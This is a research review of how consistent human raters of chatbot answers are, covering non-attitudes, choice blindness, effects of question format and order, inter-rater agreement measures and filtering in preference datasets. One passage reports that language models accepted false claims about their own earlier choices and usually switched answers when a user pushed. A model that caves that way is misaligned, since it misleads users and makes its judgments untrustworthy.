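In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions on different occasions. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to be responding at random. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that people without an opinion often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Their answers don't predict what they do or fit with their views on related subjects. Well-informed people also give such answers to questions they have never considered.

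In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people could prefer A to B in a direct choice and still give B the higher value on a numerical scale. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often have no complete ranking of their options and instead build a preference when asked, from whatever considerations seem relevant. For example, people choose differently depending on whether the same treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

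A developer can learn something about a rater's values from a constructed preference, but not from a non-attitude. The considerations behind a constructed preference are the rater's own, even if another setting would have brought out different ones. For example, a rater might favor the letter when she is thinking about convenience and the lease warning when she is thinking about money.

These findings come mostly from surveys and laboratory choices, and picking the better of two concrete answers is often easier than stating a view on public policy. But in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out that both tasks present a question with fixed options to people who may not read it closely.

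### One greeting, three scores

In most RLHF datasets, raters never see the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that allow a rough test of whether raters are consistent. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' answers on a slider from 1 to 100 with the numbers hidden. In PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had rated answers to nearly identical prompts. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, or 20%. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The scores in these 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted the pairs by probable cause.

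| Probable cause | Cases | Example of one rater's scores for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

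These figures don't show how often raters contradict themselves. The table lists 44 cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points. Calculating a rate would also require the number of identical answers that got similar scores.

The 20% figure doesn't measure how consistently a rater scores the same answer either. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs contained the same answer twice. In the others, the rater had scored two different answers and may have liked one better. In a much larger pool of pairs, about 55% had a gap of 15 points or more, both for identical prompts and for all prompts that were at least loosely similar. If prompt similarity barely affects the rate, something else must explain most of the gaps, and differences between the answers are the obvious candidate.

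Even the 44 cases may not be exact repetitions. PRISM's raters may have seen the greeting beside different answers each time, and Ghafouri and colleagues didn't control for those answers. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" could earn 100 next to a garbled reply and 50 next to a warmer one, so a rater who always ranked the answers the same way might still give the greeting different scores.

The sorting also required a lot of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues asked, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. All 18 cases of greetings, thanks and similar small talk ended up as non-attitudes, but this only weakly confirms the sorting, because the type of content was one of its criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

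### Two wordings of one request

PluriHarms contains no exact repetitions, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with nearly the same meaning. They found seven pairs and judged three to be equivalent requests in different words. On these three pairs, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
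|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 80 and 65 | 24% |

One rater scored the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat such gaps as evidence that raters respond to surface wording. The averages support this for the reactor prompts, where raters scored one wording 15 points more harmful on average, but not for the security prompts, where individual scores moved a lot but about equally in both directions. Without exact repetitions, we can't tell how many of those raters would have scored the same wording differently the second time.

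The reactor prompts may also differ in meaning. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, which a rater without technical knowledge could take for reckless management. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues say independent checks would help.

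### What flipped the harm verdicts

When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and inconsistency and average harm score were strongly negatively correlated (−0.65).

However, "inconsistency" here doesn't mean giving different answers to a repeated question. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, they calculated

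$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of an equally large random set of her scores}}$$

Suppose two raters each give five harmless prompts a score of 5. On five prompts about violence, a strict rater gives 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, while a rater who draws finer distinctions gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The variance of the violence scores divided by the variance of all ten scores is about 0.01 for the strict rater and 0.8 for the other. Each rater might repeat their own scores exactly a week later, so this ratio doesn't show whether a rater gives the same answer twice.

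The strict rater looks consistent partly because her scores for harmful prompts are near the top of the scale, where they have little room to differ. Dividing by her overall variance doesn't correct for this, because her low scores for harmless prompts keep that variance large. In a dataset about harm, the measure will therefore tend to classify strict raters as consistent and lenient ones as inconsistent. Removing the "inconsistent" raters then raises the average score and changes some verdicts, even if no rater contradicts herself.

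The details of the simulation fit this reading. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The choice of raters clearly affects the verdict, but it is still unknown whether their consistency does, or whether filtering raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

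### Defending the answer one rejected

Psychologists have also tested how firmly people hold a choice by secretly switching it. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the switches as they happened. The psychologists called this choice blindness.

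Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to RLHF. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. After some of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked the worker to explain the choice. Four times per worker, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected. The answer had no A or B label, and the worker could no longer see the two answers side by side.

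Workers didn't object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One worker had chosen an answer that said Lucifer is called the morning star because the name came from the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rival answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

The explanations suggest that many of these workers did have a preference. Wu sorted the explanations by which answer they described.

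| What the worker wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped answer | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

In over a third of the swaps, workers still described the answer they had actually picked, so they had retained something of their original choice. Eleven of the 50 workers objected at least once, and nine more described the swapping only when a questionnaire asked about it afterward. Some who didn't object may have stayed silent out of politeness or because they trusted the website.

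Raters miss a swap mainly because they forget or don't pay attention. A worker who reads two unfamiliar answers, clicks on one and moves on may not remember which was which. If she saw the pair again a week later, she might still choose the same answer for the same reasons. Wu didn't show anyone the same pair again, and lists test-retest consistency as future work.

The 91% figure also doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong, because the website recorded each choice before the swap, and ordinary labeling involves no swap. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately reversed labels, but that is a separate experiment, and the human study doesn't show that so many real labels are reversed.

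The result casts more doubt on the explanations that raters write. Workers fluently explained choices they hadn't made, and these explanations were about as long as those for real choices and took about as much time. NVIDIA required a reason for each ranking in HelpSteer3, and raters may likewise have come up with these reasons after choosing. Earlier studies that Wu cites give better evidence that preferences are partly constructed. After a switch, people's later choices between faces moved toward the face they believed they had chosen, and false feedback about political answers shifted how people intended to vote.

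Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. When Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected, nine almost always objected, but some of them relied on the reasoning they had written earlier. Without that reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% when the reasoning was present. When a user correctly stated the model's choice but called the other answer much better, the typical model switched in 91% of cases.

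### Scoring answers and comparing them

Lichtenstein and Slovic's reversals suggest that the form of the question could decide which answer wins. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this on 500 pairs of answers. One group of workers scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 7. Another group saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into choices, so that a 5 beat a 4, and checked whether these matched the second group's choices. They also had GPT-3.5 Turbo do both tasks for 42,000 pairs.

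| Results of scoring and comparing | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27% | 14% |
| Equal in both | 13% | 28% |
| A winner in one, equal in the other | 45% | 49% |
| Opposite winners | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and side-by-side comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Most of that disagreement involves a tie. Two answers can both deserve a 6 on a seven-point scale even if a reader who sees them together can name the better one. Cases where the two forms produced opposite winners are closer to a true reversal, and they made up 14% of the human results, or a third of the pairs in which both forms produced a winner.

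Different people did the scoring and the comparing, so these reversals don't show that any one person changed her mind. Even within the comparison task, a fourth worker agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time, counting a tie on just one side as half agreement. Disagreement between people could therefore explain many of the reversals. GPT-3.5 Turbo performed both tasks, and its scores and comparisons favored opposite responses on 9% of pairs, but a language model's inconsistency is weak evidence about how consistent people are.

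The workers' written comments suggest how the form of feedback could matter. For one pair, the workers who compared the answers liked the second for its density and found the first dull. The workers who scored the answers separately penalized the second for that density and for straying from the instructions, and gave the first an average score. Comparing two answers draws workers' attention to the differences between them, while scoring each one separately encourages workers to check it against the request.

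The form of the question also affected which reward model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained model improved the win rate by 11 points and the score-trained one by 5. When people scored each answer separately, the comparison-trained model gained about 4 points and the score-trained one about 5. A developer who evaluates a chatbot with the same form of question used to train it may therefore overestimate how much better users will find it.

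### Training raters and rewording the question

Raters are at least asked about the same qualities whether they score or compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change which qualities people considered. Their participants compared short drives by a delivery vehicle on a grid, not chatbot answers. Everyone first learned the points for each event, such as minus one for a move, plus one for a coin and plus 50 for reaching the goal.

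Suppose one clip shows a car picking up a coin while heading away from the goal, and another shows a car heading straight for the goal but ends before it arrives. The first is better if judged by points earned so far, but the second is better if judged by the quality of the driver's decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to use points, trained ten to use decision quality, and gave ten others neither training. Both kinds of training shifted people's choices toward the standard they had learned. Changing only the question "Which path do you prefer?" also moved choices in the intended direction, though the shift was statistically significant only for some standards and settings.

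Everyone in this experiment learned the same point values, so it shows that people with the same goals can still make different choices when they apply those goals differently. It doesn't show how strong the effect would be for chatbot answers, where raters aren't given point values. In a new game with different rules, people trained to count points still did so, but those trained to judge decisions showed no significant shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder method tired them.

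Teaching raters to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do is meant to be an improvement, because it makes the resulting data easier to learn from. But high consistency can then result from the training, so it doesn't prove that a rater had a stable preference before starting the task.

Raters may also choose differently because they know what their choices are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training an AI sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they wanted it to have. Someone who would rather receive the landlord letter might choose the lease warning every time because she thinks a chatbot ought to warn people. Repeating the question would show that she has a stable view about how chatbots should behave, but it wouldn't reveal that she would rather have the letter herself.

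### Reading, listening and the order of answers

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group of people read two answers to each of 100 prompts from PRISM, and had another group hear the same answers in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each answer. The same answer had the higher average rating in both groups for 53 of the 100 prompts, which is statistically no better than chance.

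Again, the groups contained different people, and a second group of readers might also have disagreed with the first about some winners. Broukhim and colleagues' statistical model gives better evidence that the medium matters. It separates differences between people from differences between prompts, and it fitted the data significantly better when the effect of listening could vary by prompt. Listening raised one answer's relative rating on some prompts and lowered it on others, with no overall direction.

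Context may explain part of this. Forty of the prompts made sense only with the preceding turn of the conversation, and the winner changed between reading and listening for 68% of these, compared with 35% of the self-contained prompts. Longer answers also had less of an advantage in audio, perhaps because listeners can't see how long an answer is. Listeners more often mentioned the user and help in their comments, while readers wrote more about detail.

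People in both groups heard or read the two answers one after the other and rated the second answer 2.6 points higher on average. The effect is small, but it can decide a close comparison. A developer can cancel it out on average by presenting each answer second in half of the comparisons. This doesn't make individual labels more stable, since a rater with a weak preference may still change her choice when the order changes.

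Earlier items can also affect a judgment. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which raters became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. They may have grown tired, or extreme tweets may have made later ones seem mild. In another experiment, raters found more hate speech and more offensive language when asked about each on a separate screen than when asked about both on one screen. Models trained on the labels from separate screens also performed better, so how a question is displayed can affect the quality of labels as well as their content.

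### Inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues say that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. This is their reply to the objection that much of the inconsistency comes from bored or hurried raters who click without reading, and that better pay, more time and stricter checks would fix it without a theory of preferences.

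Their own examples don't rule out the skeptic's explanation that raters were careless. More than half of the 44 PRISM cases concern greetings or factual questions with a clearly acceptable answer. A careful rater should be most consistent on these items, while a bored one is most likely to place the slider arbitrarily. Careless work is also common enough to matter. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, 12 of 106 people failed a check that paired a coherent answer with a nonsensical one.

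An inattentive rater should contradict herself on easy pairs as well as contested ones, while an attentive rater with a non-attitude, meaning no settled view, should contradict herself only on contested ones. To tell inattention from non-attitudes, a developer would have to show the same raters both kinds of pair more than once.

In opinion surveys, adding a "don't know" option, a seemingly simpler way to find people without opinions, can change the distribution of answers dramatically. But when an experiment described by Eckman and colleagues offered the option to labelers, fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels stayed the same. By contrast, the human verdict in Bansal and colleagues' comparisons was "equal" for 31% of pairs. The tasks differed, but people may find it easier to say that two answers are equally good than to say that they don't know.

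### When a 75% choice is a weak preference

A more serious reply comes from random-utility theory, which economists and psychologists use to explain variable choices. It assumes that the value a person places on each option is a fixed amount plus a random amount that changes from one occasion to the next. The Bradley-Terry model has this form. On this view, someone who picks the letter 75% of the time has a real but weak preference for it, like the lukewarm raters in the earlier example.

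If raters choose between responses probabilistically, they will sometimes contradict themselves. A rater who picks one response over another 75% of the time has a 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, chance of giving different answers on two occasions. Raters who choose at random contradict themselves half the time, but their labels only pull the score difference between the two responses toward zero. If all inconsistency were of these two kinds, developers could collect more labels without changing their method.

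Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object when the variation depends on something the reward model shouldn't learn. Suppose a rater picks the letter 90% of the time when asked which answer is more useful, and 60% of the time when asked which is more responsible. If the developer asks each question half the time, she picks the letter 75% of the time overall. A different mix of questions could produce any figure from 60% to 90%. The figure depends on the questionnaire as much as on the rater, and collecting more labels with the same questionnaire won't change that.

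A more complex model could include separate terms for the wording, the order and the rater, as Arena's ranking does for style, but it needs data in which these vary. If every rater saw the same wording, no model can estimate from their answers what they would have chosen under a different one.

### Where preferences hold steady

The evidence that ratings are stable comes mainly from pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In Bansal and colleagues' data, the pairs on which scores and comparisons agreed had the largest gaps in score. Broukhim and colleagues found that readers and listeners agreed more often on prompts with a wide gap between the two answers. The two groups favored the same answer for about 65% of the self-contained prompts. Readers' ratings also stayed steady over a session of 20 comparisons, even as the readers worked faster.

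Most scores for equivalent prompts in PluriHarms were also consistent, including 89% of those for the harmless questions about Goldman Sachs, though scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to differ. Raters are less consistent on close pairs, contested values and answers that need context to interpret.

This evidence is all indirect, because none of these experiments showed the same raters a random sample of ordinary comparisons on two occasions and reported how often they chose the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a developer could do so cheaply. If five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between the two showings, and preferably using a separate session, so that raters don't just remember their first answer.

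They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeated items for judging an individual rater, which is too few to distinguish a weak preference from random answers. The contradiction rates for those two cases are 37.5% and 50%, but with 20 repetitions the margin of error on a rater's contradiction rate is about 21 percentage points either way. The 100 repetitions per rater in their $250 example would reduce the margin to just under 10 points.

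## Why raters disagree with one another

Different raters often pick different winners from the same pair of answers. The raters who produced OpenAI's training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, which contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues instead compared crowdworkers' labels with their own choices and found 63% agreement. They used only about 320 pairs and suspected the sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

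### Correcting for chance

Two people who label pairs by flipping coins agree half the time. To allow for this, researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. With two equally common labels, p_e is 0.5, so 63% agreement gives a kappa of (0.63 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.26. The InstructGPT raters' 72.6% agreement gives about 0.45.

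When raters give almost every item the same label, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even when raw agreement is nearly perfect. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5%. The agreement expected by chance is also 99.5%, so kappa is 0. The check gives no evidence that the two would recognize the same bad pair.

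Individual labels can still be informative when agreement between raters is low. Suppose every pair has an answer most raters would choose, and each rater picks it independently with probability p. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 63% agreement implies a p of about 0.76, and a typical label would match the majority about three times out of four. But the same 63% could arise if everyone agreed on 26% of the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. In that case, most pairs would have no majority view for extra labels to reveal.

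### Agreement before and after filtering

Published kappas depend heavily on which labels the researchers count. NVIDIA's raters graded pairs from −3 to 3, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels. The weighting penalizes opposite strong preferences much more than opposite slight ones. NVIDIA then kept each pair's three closest labels and dropped the most divided pairs, a filter it later used for HelpSteer3, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Together, the two exclusions removed about 30% of the pairs.

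Keeping only the three closest of five labels can make even random labels look unanimous, because if five raters each choose A or B at random, at least three will always match. NVIDIA's six grades leave more room for disagreement than two would, but the kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3 was also calculated from the three closest labels, so it measures agreement in the data used for training rather than among all the raters.

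The table adds unfiltered figures from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and three smaller studies from 2026. In *DramaGrow*, raters compared serial dramas; in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, they compared replies in dementia care; and in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, they judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

| Data | Who is compared | Kappa or similar measure |
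|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Training raters with one another | about 0.45 |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 0.26 |
| MultiPref | Four raters per pair | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, choices inferred from scores | Three to five raters per pair | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, raw | Three to five raters per pair | 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, filtered | The three closest labels | 0.88 |
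| HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | The three closest labels | 0.89 |
| Serial dramas | Five raters, 96 pairs | 0.56 |
| Dementia care | Three raters, 400 pairs | 0.52 |
| Persuasive arguments | Raters with one another | 0.12 |

The values in the first two rows are converted from raw percentages, assuming the two labels are equally common. The other rows use several versions of the measure, so small differences between them mean little.

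In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, an AI judge matched the human majority 72% of the time, while two humans matched each other 56% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a majority vote cancels out some individual variation and is therefore easier to match. A fairer test in the same paper compared the judge and one left-out human against the same remaining raters. The judge matched them at least as well as the human did in 84% of comparisons.

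Detailed instructions can also raise agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups that labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The group asked for their personal feelings agreed 74% of the time (kappa 0.20), while the group given detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time (kappa 0.78). A short definition of hate speech did not raise agreement, and the group that received it had a kappa of 0.15.

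The guidelines gave everyone the same rule to apply, though they presumably didn't change what anyone found hateful. Röttger and colleagues call this prescriptive labeling. When raters disagree in this kind of labeling, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Descriptive labeling surveys people's own beliefs, so a disagreement may be an error or a real difference in belief, and kappa counts both the same way. RLHF projects often mix the two approaches by giving raters rules and then telling them to use their best judgment.

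### Ten reasons for a divided pair

NVIDIA's public HelpSteer2 dataset left out the pairs of answers that raters disagreed on most. Zhang and colleagues obtained all the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, in which four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if raters favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

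The researchers listed ten causes of disagreement, grouped into four classes. Three of the researchers then took 50 new pairs from each dataset on which raters had disagreed and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
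| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty answers | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got two answers, one 356 words long and the other 53. Another told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program, and got two answers that each interpreted the request sensibly. In one, the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it showed the prompt where a user would type commands.

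Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual leanings and not from error, but their evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. The researchers inferred the causes from the pairs and agreed only moderately with one another when sorting them (kappa just under 0.6). When two answers differ greatly in length, raters may disagree because their tastes differ, or because one read both answers while the other judged by length. The researchers also sorted only pairs on which raters disagreed, so the table can't show whether differences in length are more common in those pairs than in pairs on which raters agreed.

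Their tests of reward models are more conclusive. One model, trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The average gap was 1.22 for pairs that divided raters, and 1.34 when raters firmly favored opposite answers. Using a small gap to find divided pairs worked worse than guessing, with ordinary reward models scoring between 0.40 and 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. Models that predict a spread of scores did better.

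On MultiPref, an AI judge named a winner about as often when raters were divided (74% of pairs) as when they agreed on one (73%). When raters were split between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A chatbot that refuses whenever some people would want a refusal will therefore lose points on a benchmark that uses such a judge. A chatbot that asks what the user meant may also lose points. On underspecified prompts, clarifying questions averaged 6.9 out of 10, while answers that covered several readings averaged 8.5.

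### The same pairs, judged two ways

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tried to separate the effects of the pair of answers, the rater and the form of the question. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 graduate students as raters. Two students judged each pair, once by scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and once by comparing the two answers. The instructions asked about "quality" without defining it.

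| Choices compared | Same choice | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 0.38 |
| Two raters, both comparing | 59% | 0.40 |
| One rater, scoring and comparing | 60% | 0.50 |

RLHF usually uses direct comparisons, partly because researchers consider them more reliable than scores, but here they produced hardly any more agreement than scores did. Raters' choices in one format matched their own choices in the other only somewhat more closely than they matched other raters' choices in the same format. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from consistent differences between raters, but much of it doesn't.

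Pairs that sharply divided the two students in one format rarely did so in the other. The overlap between the two sets of divisive pairs was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas unrelated sets of that size would score roughly 0.11 to 0.15. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few pairs are ambiguous under all conditions. With only two raters per pair, though, chance strongly affects which pairs look divisive.

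The low overlap is better evidence against lasting differences in taste as the main cause. If one student always liked brief answers and the other detailed ones, they should have disagreed about the same pair of answers both times. The change of format may have shifted their attention, or they may have been inconsistent. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody repeated the same format.

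Dsouza and Kovatchev also had small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, label each pair by choosing the answer to which they assigned the higher probability. The models agreed with one another much more than the students did, with kappas of 0.75 or higher, but three of the five comparisons were between a model and its own fine-tuned version, which makes the agreement less impressive. The pairs that divided the models were almost never those that divided people (overlap below 0.07). A developer who replaced human raters with several such models would get more consistent labels, but the dataset would no longer show where people disagree.

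### Four explanations and how to test them

In the landlord example, some raters may prefer the ready-made letter (A) and others the warning to check the lease (B). This disagreement could have at least four explanations, and each requires different evidence.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater overlooks a wrong notice period in the letter | She withdraws her label when shown the mistake |
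| Different readings of "helpful" | One rater thinks the tenant wants wording, another thinks the tenant wants to know how to proceed | The labels converge once the prompt supplies the missing context |
| Different tastes | One rater likes finished text, another likes brief advice | Each rater leans the same way on many unrelated pairs |
| Different values | One rater thinks chatbots should warn people unasked, another finds this patronizing | The split survives agreement on the facts and the tenant's situation |

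A rater's values, unlike their tastes, extend to the answers other people get. A rater who likes brief answers can accept that others get long ones, but a rater who thinks chatbots should warn people probably wants everyone to get the warning. Developers could ask raters directly whether a preference is only for themselves or for everyone.

Some disagreement comes from error, and some labels can only be mistakes. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to check Anthropic's data and found pairs with two identical answers and pairs with one empty answer. They also found pairs for which GPT-4 preferred the rejected answer, but this shows only that GPT-4 disagreed with the rater. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a better way to identify errors. Its raters decide whether one sentence follows from another and explain their labels, then later judge whether the explanations, including their own, hold up. A label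 counts as an error if the rater who gave it no longer supports it. If several different labels for the same item survive this check, they count as real variation.

Raters may disagree because they interpret a vague request differently. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by adding context to vague requests. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might say that the user has high blood pressure. Agreement between human raters rose by about 3 to 5 points. Raters who saw the context also had to check each answer against it before choosing, which may have caused some of the increase. Missing context therefore explains part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it in these examples.

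Raters can also interpret the scale differently. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first round of ratings had a kappa of 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.34 for verbosity, even though anyone can see how long an answer is. NVIDIA then clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept the three closest ratings. Kappa rose to 0.71 for helpfulness and 0.54 for verbosity. Because NVIDIA made these changes together, the effect of the clearer guidelines alone is unknown.

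Testing whether raters disagree because of different tastes or values requires many labels from each rater and a record of who gave them. MultiPref would be suitable, since its 189 raters judged about 225 pairs each. Researchers could split each rater's pairs in half and check whether raters who tended to choose the shorter answer in one half also did so in the other. To test for differences in values, they would need to ask raters further questions or compare groups of people with different backgrounds.

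Raters may also prefer different answers while finding both acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three answers to a prompt separately, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers won majority support. For instance, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could accept both 1957, when Malaya gained independence, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

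Chua and colleagues' experiment shows that people often accept more than one answer when the question allows it, which a forced choice can't record. Two or more answers had majority support on 79% of prompts. Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence of several valid points of view, but leniency alone would explain it. Participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the figure would still have been about 80%.

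Most datasets contain too little information to test any of these explanations. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or a single consensus label. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most of its InstructGPT comparisons. With one label per pair, an error, an unusual reading, a taste and a moral conviction all look the same in the data, and nobody can see whether another rater would have chosen differently. Recording which rater gave each label would still help. A rater who picks the shorter answer in 190 of 200 unrelated pairs probably has a taste for short answers.

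### When disagreement is noise

Developers have good reason to treat disagreement on some questions as noise. If one answer gives 17 × 6 as 102 and the other gives 112, and raters split over which is correct, some of them are wrong. Averaging their votes works well if they make independent mistakes and are right more often than not. If each rater is right 76% of the time, a majority of three is right about 85% of the time and a majority of five about 91%.

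Filtering can also make a dataset more useful. NVIDIA excluded about half of the annotations it collected for HelpSteer2. A Llama reward model trained on the remaining 10,000 or so pairs scored 88.8% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for one trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset. The two datasets also differ in age, answers and type of label, so the gap can't be attributed to filtering alone. Every pair in RewardBench has a designated winner, which favors training data that leaves out pairs on which raters disagreed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement can come from individual preferences as well as misunderstanding, and they chose a cutoff to balance keeping data against reducing noise.

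Majority voting fails when raters make the same mistake. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, evaluators approved 70% of the wrong answers from a model trained on Arena votes. If five such evaluators judged each answer independently, a majority would approve about 84% of the wrong ones. Their labels would also agree more often than those of raters who were guessing, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would be more likely to keep them.

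## What datasets with diverse raters show

To find out whether raters' disagreements are related to their backgrounds, researchers need diverse raters and a record of who gave each label. The early preference datasets had little of either.

### Who labeled the early data

OpenAI hired 40 contractors for InstructGPT. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 raters and 169,352 comparisons for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, or almost 1,500 per rater on average. Anthropic did not balance the raters by age, gender or ethnicity. Only one rater judged each prompt, and the public data doesn't show which one, so outsiders can't check whether older and younger raters chose differently. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* adds that RLHF data has often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students, groups that don't represent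 the world's population.

### Datasets built to vary the raters

In DICES, a dataset that Lora Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, several people with different backgrounds judge the safety of each chatbot conversation. The dataset treats their disagreement as information about safety rather than as error to remove. Zhang and colleagues point out that it covers only safety, not general preferences.

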